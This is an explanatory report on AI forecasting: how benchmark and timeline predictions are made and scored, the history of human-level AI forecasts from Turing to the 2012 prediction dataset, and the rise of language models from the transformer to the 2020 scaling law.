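# Progress in text generation since 2020 and why AI forecasts keep missing

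## What AI forecasts predict and how they are scored

People have been forecasting the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) since the 1950s, and for most of that time the usual complaint was that they expected human-level AI too soon. Since 2020, the better-documented errors have been in the other direction, with forecasters mostly underestimating how well text-writing programs would do in exams. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (generalists with a proven record in scored contests) gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems later reached on four tests, and specialists gave 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of more recent forecasts, including his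 own, and found that nearly everyone except the heads of AI companies had tended to guess too low. These findings don't contradict the older complaint, because they are mostly about test results rather than the date of human-level AI.

### Language models and their tests

These programs are language models, which take a stretch of text and assign a probability to every word or part of a word that could come next. To write, a model picks one of the more likely options, adds it to the text, and repeats the step on the longer text. Chatbots produce everything this way, whether a recipe or a proof.

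The model's probabilities depend on a very large set of numbers, which are adjusted during training. A computer runs the model over a very large body of text, compares its probabilities with the piece that actually came next, and shifts the numbers to make that piece slightly more probable. Loss measures the model's error, so lower is better. It is usually calculated as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true next piece, averaged over the text. The loss is 0.69 on a piece the model gave 50% and 3.0 on a piece it gave 5%. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers). Scaling laws are fitted formulas that relate loss to training compute fairly closely.

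A model's loss is a poor guide to whether it could pass a chemistry exam, so researchers also score and compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. Two benchmarks come up constantly in the forecasting record. MMLU, from 2020, consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, with four options each, so blind guessing scores about 25%. MATH, from 2021, consists of competition mathematics problems for which the model must produce the answer itself, so guessing scores close to zero.

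### Scores, dates and effects

A forecast of a benchmark score has a set deadline. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) describes a contest in which forecasters predicted, in late summer 2021, the best result that any system would have reached on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Such questions also need rules about which results count. The best admissible result on MATH for June 2023 was 69.6%. Shortly after the deadline, a version of GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released that year, scored 84.3%, almost 15 points higher, with the help of a tool for running code. Readers of Steinhardt's next report, *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), argued over whether such a result should qualify, because the MATH question had originally excluded calculators. The dispute was about rules, which people can settle in advance.

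Timeline predictions, which name the date when human-level AI will exist, can't be checked this way. If a researcher says 2047, nothing that happens in 2026 can prove her wrong unless human-level AI arrives early. Her record on short-term questions doesn't clearly show whether her date is right, either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey in which 421 people forecast benchmark scores for the end of 2025 and also said when they expected machines to outperform human workers at everything. Half of them expected this by 2030, and they forecast the benchmarks about as well as those who gave later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute similarly found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

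The third sort of forecast concerns effects in the world, such as revenue or jobs. Some of these can be scored quickly. Respondents in the survey that Epoch AI analysed predicted that the combined annualised revenue (the current pace of sales stated as a yearly sum) of three leading developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, would be $16 billion by the end of 2025. It was $30.4 billion. Some respondents may have answered too low because they took the question to mean revenue over the whole calendar year, though Epoch AI thought few had done so. Employment forecasts are harder to score because employment changes slowly and for many reasons, so a forecaster who predicts the right number may still be wrong about the cause.

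None of these can be inferred from another. A person can expect benchmark scores to rise sharply and still think human-level AI is decades away, because she doubts that the tests resemble work. Naam supports that doubt in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* with data from inside OpenAI and Google, where by his reading AI systems manage far shorter tasks than trends in benchmark results would imply. If he is right, the people who underestimated scores may have been more accurate about usefulness, though the revenue figure suggests otherwise.

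### Human-level AI, AGI and HLMI

In this report, "human-level AI" is a general term for a machine that matches people across most mental work. The more common term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), has no agreed definition, so researchers who want answers they can compare have to write their own.

The longest-running series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group that polls people who publish at the main AI conferences. It uses the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) uses a version in which HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were asked to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to ignore work in which being human is itself the point, such as serving on a jury. This is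 a very high bar, because "every task" includes plumbing and surgery as well as desk work.

Other definitions are much less demanding. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll that defined AGI as a system able to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of the 103 researchers polled, 22.3% said it already existed. The poll is small, so I would not rely on the percentage, but nobody could seriously give that answer about HLMI while machines cannot wire a house. For one question, the organisers of the 2022 tournament named a judge instead of defining AGI. They asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that it exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. A named judge makes the question easy to settle, but forecasters must then partly predict Bostrom's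 opinion.

A forecast date means very little without the question that produced it, because a small change in wording can move the answer by more than half a century. Grace and colleagues put the HLMI question to some respondents and asked others when every occupation would be fully automatable, again by machines that do the work better and more cheaply. The two events sound nearly the same, but the combined answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026) reports that the dates were 2042 and 2098 in the next round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024. Grace and colleagues say that they do not know what accounts for the gap. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue undisturbed, and the people asked about occupations first considered particular cases such as truck drivers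 and surgeons, which may have led them to give later dates.

### Distributions, medians and calibration

A forecast distribution assigns probabilities to all the possible results, so it shows how sure the forecaster is, which a single number does not. Suppose she is predicting next June's best score on a benchmark. Her median might be 60%, meaning she thinks a higher and a lower score are equally likely. Her 5th percentile might be 45%, meaning she sees one chance in twenty of a lower score, and her 95th percentile might be 80%, meaning she sees one chance in twenty of a higher score. Her 90% interval is then 45% to 80%.

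Percentiles also measure how surprising a result was. When Steinhardt compared his forecasts with the results of June 2023, the MATH score fell at his 41st percentile and the MMLU score at his 66th. His median forecast was slightly too high for MATH and somewhat too low for MMLU, but neither result was very surprising given his forecasts.

Forecasts of dates are summarized less directly. Each respondent to the survey by Grace and colleagues gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three pairs and then averaged the curves. The averaged curve for HLMI reaches 50% in 2047. That year is not the median respondent's answer, although press reports often treat the two as the same. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement. The form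 of the question also affects the results. Respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put the 50% point for HLMI 17 years away, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. Nobody knows which form gives better answers, so the researchers weight them equally.

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If she is well calibrated, about 70% of the events she gives a 70% chance will happen, and her 90% intervals will contain the result about 90% of the time. Calibration can only be judged over many forecasts.

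### The Brier score

The Brier score is the simplest way to turn such a record into a number. For an event that either happens or does not, it is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

Suppose two forecasters, Anna and Ben, predict whether any language model will score at least 60% on a certain exam by next June. Anna puts the probability at 80% and Ben puts it at 30%.

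| | Probability given | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Ben | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.09 |

Anna wins easily if a model reaches 60%, and Ben wins if none does. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens, so that score is a useful baseline for judging anyone who claims to know more.

Squaring the difference has a purpose. Suppose that Anna gives the same probability *q* to many events and that a fraction *f* of them happen. Her average score is then

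(*q* − *f*)² + *f*(1 − *f*).

If a forecaster gives 80% and only 60% of the events occur, she scores 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.28, which is worse than the 0.24 she would have scored by saying 60%. The same algebra holds beforehand, with *f* as the chance she privately believes in, so her expected score is best only when she states exactly that chance. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) recounts that Glenn Brier, who proposed the score in 1950, remarked that nobody could "game" it.

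The first term in the formula measures calibration. The second falls only when a forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones, an ability usually called sharpness. If 60 of 100 events happen and Anna says 60% to all of them, she is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. For the same events, Ben gives 90% to a group of 60, of which 54 happen, and 15% to the other 40, of which 6 happen. He is also perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts are sharper, and he scores about 0.11. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains that a proper score rewards both calibration and sharpness. A benchmark score can take many values, so a forecast of one can be scored by asking a Brier question at every threshold (will it pass 50%? 51%?) and adding up the Brier scores.

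The loss used to train language models is the logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) treats such rules as tools both for judging forecasts and for fitting probability distributions to data. A language model in training is in effect forecasting the next piece of text, and each prediction is scored immediately, while people forecasting AI learn only a handful of outcomes a year.

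Timeline predictions provide few results to score, and a single result may barely separate forecasters who disagree widely. The survey by Grace and colleagues gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027. If 2027 passes without it, that forecast gets a Brier score of 0.01, while a sceptic's forecast of 1% gets 0.0001. Lower scores are better, so the sceptic does better, but by only 0.0099, even though the two probabilities differed by a factor of ten.

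An average can also hide a weakness in one subject. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and specialists were almost equally accurate over the 38 questions of the 2022 tournament that had resolved, despite the wide gap between them on AI. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that move slowly, and mechanical rules are hard to beat on both.

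### One miss and several misses

A perfectly calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals will miss the result on one question in ten on average, so a single miss is not strong evidence of poor calibration. Over ten unrelated questions, the chance of at least one miss is about 65%. The forecasting platform can also contribute to misses. Steinhardt notes that the platform for the 2021 contest limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter on some questions, which could have made their intervals narrower than they wanted.

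When a forecaster misses several times, the direction of the misses matters. If results often fall outside her intervals, some above and some below, she is overconfident and should widen the intervals. Steinhardt thinks most novices are overconfident in this way. If the results keep landing above the intervals, her forecasts are biased low, and widening the intervals would only hide the bias. A calibrated forecaster sees a result above her 95th percentile one time in twenty, so she would see four in a row on unrelated questions about once in 160,000 tries.

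But a better model tends to do better on all benchmarks at once. Epoch AI observes that scores on the five benchmarks in its survey were quite correlated, perhaps because they reflect one underlying capability. Suppose that after one score surprises on the high side, each further score has an even chance of doing the same. A calibrated forecaster would then have four high misses about once in 160 tries. If the benchmarks moved in perfect step, one high miss would guarantee the other three, and the chance of all four would be one in twenty. The true value lies somewhere in between, and nobody has enough benchmarks and years of data to estimate it precisely.

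A miss on a second benchmark in the same month adds less evidence of bias than it seems to. A miss a year later is stronger evidence, because the forecasters have seen their first error and had the chance to correct for it. Misses in other fields help to distinguish a bias about AI from general caution. In the 2022 tournament, for example, the people who underestimated AI progress overestimated how fast green hydrogen would become cheap.

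## Predictions of human-level AI from 1950 to 2011

The belief that AI researchers always expect human-level AI too soon goes back to a few famous statements by the founders of the field. Most of these were too optimistic, some by decades. But several are milder in the original than in later retellings, and Marvin Minsky denied making the most extreme one. In a 1972 poll, most researchers expected a much longer wait than the founders did.

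### The founders' predictions

The British mathematician Alan Turing made the first of these predictions in 1950. He had proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) gives his forecast as a 30% pass rate by 2000. That was too early, since no program in 2000 could fool judges that often. The forecast was also only about conversation, not human-level AI. Retellings tend to drop the 30%, as the same paper does a page later when it lists the prediction as "An AI will pass the Turing test by 2000".

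Herbert Simon, one of the first AI researchers, went further in a talk in 1957. He said that there were already machines that could think, learn and create, and that in a "visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. Muehlhauser (2016), who read many early predictions in context for the Open Philanthropy Project, a research funder, points out that Simon set no date for this. Simon did predict that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

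Many of Simon's colleagues thought that anyone who understood great chess would understand thinking in general, so a forecast about chess was partly a forecast about AI in general. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) argues that the founders had fair grounds for optimism, because computers were already doing calculations that only highly skilled people could do, and nobody had good reason to think that parsing an English sentence would be harder. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name, proposed that ten men could make a significant advance in one summer on at least one of several problems, including language, abstraction and self-improvement. Progress on all of them was far slower than the proposal suggested.

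In his most quoted line, from 1960, Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that this meant human-level AI, because Simon added that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. But people can have a comparative advantage even if machines are better at everything, as long as the machines' lead is smaller in some tasks than in others. Simon's qualification was about which jobs would be profitable to automate. He still wrongly predicted that machines would be technically able to do all of them by 1980. This was not a prediction of HLMI, which also requires machines to do every task more cheaply than people.

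The mathematician I. J. Good's predictions are easier to check because he gave dates and ranges. Muehlhauser quotes Good's (1959) guess, in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or about 13 to 30 years. Good assumed that someone would build one within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he gave 1978 as the date, at a cost of roughly $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. He reasoned that the main difficulty was matching the latent intelligence of a small lizard. After that, he thought, a machine as clever as a baby would mostly be a matter of money, and one as clever as Newton would cost only a little more.

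*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Good thought it more probable than not that one would exist before the end of the twentieth century. In 1962 he had given the date as 1978, and by 1970 he had moved it to 1994, give or take ten years. All of these forecasts failed.

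Minsky, who had helped organise the Dartmouth workshop, was vaguer. In 1961 he said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". They had not done so when he died in 2016, but "may" makes the statement hard to fault. In 1967 he wrote more firmly that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. If a generation is 25 or 30 years, that forecast had failed by the late 1990s.

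### The quotation in *Life* magazine

In November 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach wrote in *Life* that Minsky had told him a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person in "three to eight years". According to one history that Muehlhauser cites, Minsky denied it as soon as he saw it in print and wrote a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997 he said Darrach had made the quotation up. Writers still use it as proof of how wild early AI forecasts were.

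There are good reasons to believe Minsky's denial. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said many of its quotations were imaginary or badly out of context. Darrach misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about and called Turing "Ronald". He also claimed the robot could explore the Moon for months without instructions, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Still, Muehlhauser was looking for a copy of Minsky's rebuttal as late as 2016, so the details of the denial come from other people's accounts.

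Minsky later said that he had shared the view of John McCarthy, another Dartmouth organiser, that an intelligent machine might take anywhere from four to four hundred years to build. McCarthy was giving a similar range by 1972, but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky agreeing with it is from 1981. Minsky may have remembered himself as more cautious than he was. His optimistic statement of 1967 is a more reliable guide to his views at the time.

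### The sceptics and the 1972 poll

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was also at Dartmouth but was much more cautious. He wrote in 1963 that the day when machines might outsmart people and take over was "a long way in the future", if it ever came. In the same article he warned that technology forecasts are usually too conservative, because people extend the past in a straight line while technology tends to grow exponentially. At a panel in 1961, Minsky bet that an existing IBM computer could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce of Bell Labs, who said he was no expert on computers, asked him how long that would take and whether he would live to see it.

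Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early publications on AI contain no forecast of when human-level systems would arrive. He suggests that sceptics may have had less motive than optimists to write about the question. If so, the published predictions make the field look more optimistic than it was.

A poll avoids much of this problem because it includes people who would never have volunteered a date. Donald Michie, who ran the machine intelligence department at the University of Edinburgh, conducted the only one from this period. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) uses archives to show that Michie first tried the questions at a small meeting on Lake Como in June 1972. He then put them to 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. He published the answers as a graph in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie,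 1973), where he remarked that nobody had an objective basis for predicting the rate of progress, so samples of opinion were all anyone could offer.

Of the respondents, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. (The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) Muehlhauser takes these percentages from a table in Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*. Almost three quarters of the respondents therefore expected a longer wait than Simon had in 1960. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* overstates this by claiming that almost all of them expected it to take more than 20 years, which is inconsistent with the 27%.

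The median answer was 50 years, while nearly all later surveys up to 2015 had medians of 30 to 40 (Grace 2015, *Michie and overoptimism*). The comparison is rough because respondents seem to have had only five options, so people who thought 35 years most likely may have rounded up to 50, and nobody asked how confident they were. But the poll contains several times as many opinions as the eleven other pre-1980 predictions Grace could find in the main collection, and it is the best available evidence of what the field as a whole believed.

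When Grace was writing, only the 27% had turned out to be wrong. The 50-year mark passed in 2022 without human-level AI, so nearly six in ten respondents have now predicted it too early, even though most respondents were not optimists by the standards of their time.

### Why expectations fell

Machine translation was an early public disappointment. In 1966 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences reported that nobody had produced a machine translation of general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of one. The US government then cancelled all its funding for translation projects.

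Michie blamed the assumption that a machine could translate a text without understanding its subject, and borrowed an example from the researcher Terry Winograd. In one sentence, city councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration because "they" feared violence. In a second, the reason is that "they" advocated revolution. The grammar is identical, but "they" means the councilmen in the first sentence and the women in the second. A translator working into French has to know which, because French has different words for a male and a female "they", and the answer depends on knowing how councils and protesters behave. In the 1970s programmers had to supply such knowledge by hand, and there was no obvious limit to how much a machine would need.

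Similar trouble arose in other areas of AI. A program that solved a small puzzle by searching through possible moves would fail on a larger one, because the number of combinations grew too fast for any computer to handle. Danny Hillis visited the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1974, when it was growing explosively. When he returned as a graduate student a few years later, the researchers had found that their methods did not seem to work on larger, more complicated problems.

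The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had predicted much of this in 1965 in "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. He described a cycle in which AI researchers had an early success, made grand claims and then ran into unexpected difficulties. He also argued that people rely on context and on unconscious processes that the programs of the day lacked. Armstrong and colleagues call his predictions "astoundingly prescient", particularly for an outsider with no background in computing.

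Dreyfus probably didn't change many minds, however. Muehlhauser found that AI researchers hardly responded to him and often misrepresented him when they did. One historian of the field thinks they might have acted on his points much sooner if he had been less aggressive. Muehlhauser believes he would have sided with the sceptics if he had studied the field for more than 40 hours at the time, but might well have believed Simon and Minsky if he had studied it for fewer than 15. He admits he can't really know, because he already knew what had happened when he read Dreyfus.

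The report by James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician, had more immediate effects. He surveyed British AI research for a government-backed review published in 1973. According to Powell, Lighthill wanted money moved from building robots to biomedical and industrial uses. The British government then ended support for AI research at all but two universities. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, cut its AI funding around the same time. These cuts were severe, but they can't be the main reason that researchers lowered their expectations. Michie took his poll the year before Lighthill's report was published, and most respondents already thought human-level AI was more than 20 years away. Long experience with programs that failed outside the laboratory is a better explanation.

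### The expert systems boom

Funding for AI returned in the early 1980s with expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists to one narrow kind of decision. The first commercial success, R1, helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure orders for new computers, and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The chemicals company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use by 1988 and another 500 in development. During the 1980s, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars to billions.

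The promises made during this boom were different from the earlier ones, though it is often described as a repeat of the same mistake. Companies bought expert systems to get better at processing orders or diagnosing faults, and most of the excitement was about these uses. There were exceptions, such as the ten-year project to build "intelligent computers" that Japan announced in 1981. In 1982 *Fortune* magazine opened an article by asking whether AI was on the threshold of a breakthrough, but spent the rest of it on how hard it was to make even simple programs work.

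The strongest evidence is that few people published a date. The collection of predictions Muehlhauser examined has only three individual forecasts of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three estimated when computers would match the brain's processing power, and none depended on expert systems.

Senior researchers worried openly about repeating the 1960s. The phrase "AI winter", which now refers to any slump in the field's funding and reputation, comes from a 1984 panel discussion near the height of the boom. Drew McDermott, who chaired it, used the phrase to warn that expectations might be too high and could lead to a disaster he hoped to prevent.

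### The saying that AI is always twenty years away

Nobody seems to know who first said that AI is always twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala treat it as a "folk theorem", in the form that AI is always 15 to 25 years in the future, and cite no source. They also test a second folk theorem, that people predict AI for the end of their own lives, which Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, proposed in 2007. So the twenty-year saying was familiar by 2012, but it is unclear how much older it is.

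Good guessed 20 years in 1959, and Simon wrote "within twenty years" in 1960. Either forecast could have inspired the saying, but neither shows when it began, because the saying makes sense only after several such forecasts have failed.

By 1972 people had given up predicting that AI would arrive soon, and they published almost no dates for the next twenty years. So the claim that they were always promising AI in two decades also describes this period poorly. Grace reached much the same conclusion from Michie's poll.

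Armstrong and Sotala also report the usual explanation for the saying. A researcher who predicts AI in about twenty years gets credit for working on something important, but will probably have retired or moved on before anyone can check. This is plausible, but people who honestly believed their predictions could just as easily have given the same dates.

### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 dates

Armstrong and Sotala were the first to test these ideas on a large collection of predictions. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had assembled it for the Singularity Institute, which researched the risks of advanced AI and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They searched the literature from 1950 onwards and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 included a timeline for human-level AI.

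Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year:

- If the forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down.
- If the forecaster gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year.
- If the source was a group of experts, he took the answer of the median expert.
- If the forecaster dated only something more or less capable than human-level AI, he used that date without adjusting it.

He had to use his judgement for phrases like "within thirty years", which could mean a deadline or a range.

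These rules make the dates comparable but discard most of the uncertainty. Good's "1994, give or take ten years" becomes 1994. McCarthy's "five to 500 years" would become a date about 250 years away, which he clearly didn't mean. The rules also count a poll of 67 people as one prediction, the same as a remark by one novelist.

The predicted dates were widely scattered, often fifty years apart. Armstrong and Sotala attributed 62 of them to experts and 33 to non-experts. The date fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction in 21 of the expert cases (34%) and 13 of the non-expert cases (39%). They called the expert figure weak evidence for the folk theorem, which is about right. A third of the dates is a lot for a ten-year window, but about two thirds fell outside it, so the "always" in the theorem is wrong.

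Armstrong and Sotala also looked at the 15 predictions that had already failed and found a similar pattern. They concluded that expertise added nothing, since experts, non-experts and people who had been proved wrong all seemed to guess alike. They had expected this because people who forecast the arrival of AI get almost no feedback on their guesses.

There was less support for the idea that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's year of death for 55 predictions, and they compared it with the predicted year of AI. If people hoped that AI would arrive just in time to save them, the two dates should be close together. They were within five years of each other in only 12 of the 55 predictions (22%), and some of those matches would occur by chance, so there is little sign that fear of death shaped the predictions.

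### The misread column

The claim about experts was based on a mistake. In a correction published by AI Impacts in 2016, Katja Grace pointed out that the public version of the data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. It had eight columns for how each person had reached the prediction, such as "causal model", "outside view" or "expert authority". The label "expert authority" applied to 62 predictions, the same as the number of supposed experts, and the other 33 matched the number of supposed non-experts. Sotala agreed that he and Armstrong must have misread the column.

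In practice, "expert authority" mostly meant that an expert had given a date without explaining it, or that a non-expert had relied on experts. An AI researcher who based a date on a model of computing power therefore counted as a non-expert. I. J. Good, Hans Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil each appeared in both groups, because they had explained some of their predictions and not others. Darrach, the journalist behind the disputed quotation in *Life*, counted as an expert. Groups that overlap like this would tend to give similar dates whether or not expertise matters.

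Armstrong and colleagues had already repeated the claim in 2014, adding that the standard deviation (a measure of spread) was 26 years for expert dates and 27 for non-expert dates. Those figures depend on the same column, so they aren't evidence about experts either.

Grace did not have time to classify every forecaster properly, but AI Impacts had an edited version of the data that sorted forecasters by occupation. Armstrong used it to recalculate how far ahead each group's predicted dates were. "AGI researchers" here means people who work specifically on general-purpose AI.

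| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to choose a date 10 to 25 years away, and half of the people outside the field expected it to take more than 75 years. Part of the gap may be self-selection, since someone who thinks general-purpose AI is a century away is unlikely to make a career of it. Armstrong warned that the data were "incredibly sparse", so the exact percentages are not very reliable. They also show only which group was more optimistic, since most of the dates were still in the future and the predictions could not yet be checked for accuracy.

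The finding about the cluster still holds, because it doesn't depend on who counts as an expert. Of the original 95 dates, 34 (36%) fell 16 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong reads the recalculated figures as showing that every group except "others" still favoured dates 10 to 25 years ahead over other periods of the same length. The wide scatter and the negative result about people's lifespans also still hold.

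### Three circles of forecasters

Even the cluster may reflect the habits of a small number of people. Muehlhauser sorted 65 individual forecasts from the edited collection by who had made them. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, before 1971. Another 18 came from a close-knit group of futurists who met in the 1990s, many of them on mailing lists about the future of technology. A further 23 came from interviews that a blogger, Alexander Kruel, conducted in 2011 and 2012. Together these make 46 of the 65, or about 70%. (Muehlhauser lists 29 forecasts as "other", but only 19 would fit his total.)

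The futurists knew one another and had discussed these questions for years, so their 18 forecasts carry much less information than 18 independent ones would. Kruel's interviewees were more varied and included a leading mathematician, a historian and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. But he asked them nearly the same questions within about two years, so their answers are more like one small survey than a record of opinion over time.

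The way the predictions were collected probably favoured these circles. The contractors who searched for them were working with MIRI, whose website LessWrong had published most of Kruel's interviews and whose co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky belonged to the group of futurists. In his own reading, Muehlhauser found several suitable forecasts that the collection lacked, and he suspects that people with contacts in mainstream machine learning would have found a rather different set. A better record would have needed regular polls like Michie's, but Muehlhauser knows of no other survey of experts on the question until 2005.

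## How text generation improved from 2017 to 2023

Before 2019 no program could reliably write a coherent page on whatever subject a user chose. By March 2023 one had passed a simulated bar exam, including the essays. The programs of the 1970s had stalled partly because someone had to type in every fact by hand. Language models learn facts from the text they are trained to predict, so researchers could improve them by adding text and computing power, and much of the progress came that way. The rest came from cheaper discoveries that nobody could have predicted from a chart of computing power: how to divide computing power between model size and training data, how to phrase questions, and how to train a finished model to follow instructions.

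### The transformer

In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer, the network design behind all of these models. They built it for machine translation. Many translation programs of the time read a sentence one word at a time and kept a running summary. This was slow because the computer could not start on the tenth word until it had finished the ninth. Details from early in a long sentence also tended to fade from the summary.

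For each word, a transformer calculates how much weight to give to other words in the passage, rather than relying on a running summary. It then mixes in information from those words in proportion to their weights. This operation is called attention. In the sentence about the councilmen who refused a permit because "they" feared violence, a well-trained network can give "councilmen" a large weight when it processes "they". Earlier translation programs combined attention with other components, which Vaswani and colleagues removed.

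The transformer beat the best previous English-to-German result by more than 2 points on BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches human ones. For English to French, training took 3.5 days on eight graphics processors, a small fraction of the computation the best earlier systems had needed. In the long run, the speed mattered more than the higher score, because it let developers train much larger models on much more text. A transformer trains quickly because it can process all the words of a passage at the same time, which suits chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel.

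### GPT-2's stories

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes GPT-2 as a direct scale-up of the company's previous model, with more than ten times the parameters and training data.

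GPT-2's best-known sample is a story about unicorns. The researchers supplied two sentences, in which a scientist finds a herd of unicorns in a remote Andean valley and learns that they speak perfect English. GPT-2 continued: "The scientist named the population, after their distinctive horn, Ovid's Unicorn." The story stays on its subject and reads like a news report, but the next sentence gives the unicorns four horns. Platypus Innovation Blog's *GPT-2* (2019) called the result "still very very impressive" but warned that the researchers had discarded the bad samples.

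OpenAI admitted to choosing the published GPT-2 samples by hand. On subjects that came up often in the training text, such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*, the model produced a reasonable passage about half the time. On technical or obscure subjects it could do badly. It repeated itself, sometimes described fires burning under water, and changed topic without warning.

GPT-2 could also do a few tasks that nobody had trained it for. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, gave it a document followed by questions and let it continue the text. On CoQA, a benchmark of questions about short passages, it scored 55 out of 100, which equalled or beat three of the four baseline systems, without using the benchmark's 127,000 training examples. It also set a record of 70.7% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can interpret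 ambiguous pronouns like the one in Terry Winograd's sentence. People score above 92% and guessing scores about 50%, so GPT-2 was roughly halfway between guessing and a human reader.

Online comments about GPT-2 were mostly admiring. One reader in the Tildes thread *better language models and their implications* wrote that earlier models "seemed to meander through sentences", whereas GPT-2's text had a clear beginning, middle and end. A reader in the MetaFilter thread *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (latkes, 2019) found it "somewhat depressing that there's no big new idea".

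The complaint was accurate, but it could also have been a reason to expect further progress, since researchers who had got this far mainly by enlarging an existing design could enlarge it again. OpenAI said in the announcement itself that it expected performance on language tasks to keep rising with more computing and data. The forecast was correct, but nobody could have scored it because it gave no number or date.

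### The scaling law of 2020

The numbers came eleven months later. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that loss fell along smooth curves as they increased the model's size, its data or its training compute. For training compute the curve is

*L* = (*C*₀ / *C*)^0.05

- *L* is the model's loss.
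- *C* is the training compute. Kaplan and colleagues count it in petaflop-days, each equal to 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or a day's work for a machine that does a thousand trillion operations a second. The formula assumes that the developer has chosen the best model size for that amount of compute and has enough data.
- *C*₀ is a constant fitted to the results, about 310 million petaflop-days. It is the compute at which the formula would give a loss of exactly 1. Its value depends on how the researchers cut text into pieces, so it has no deeper meaning.
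- The exponent, 0.05, is also fitted. It sets how quickly loss falls as compute rises.

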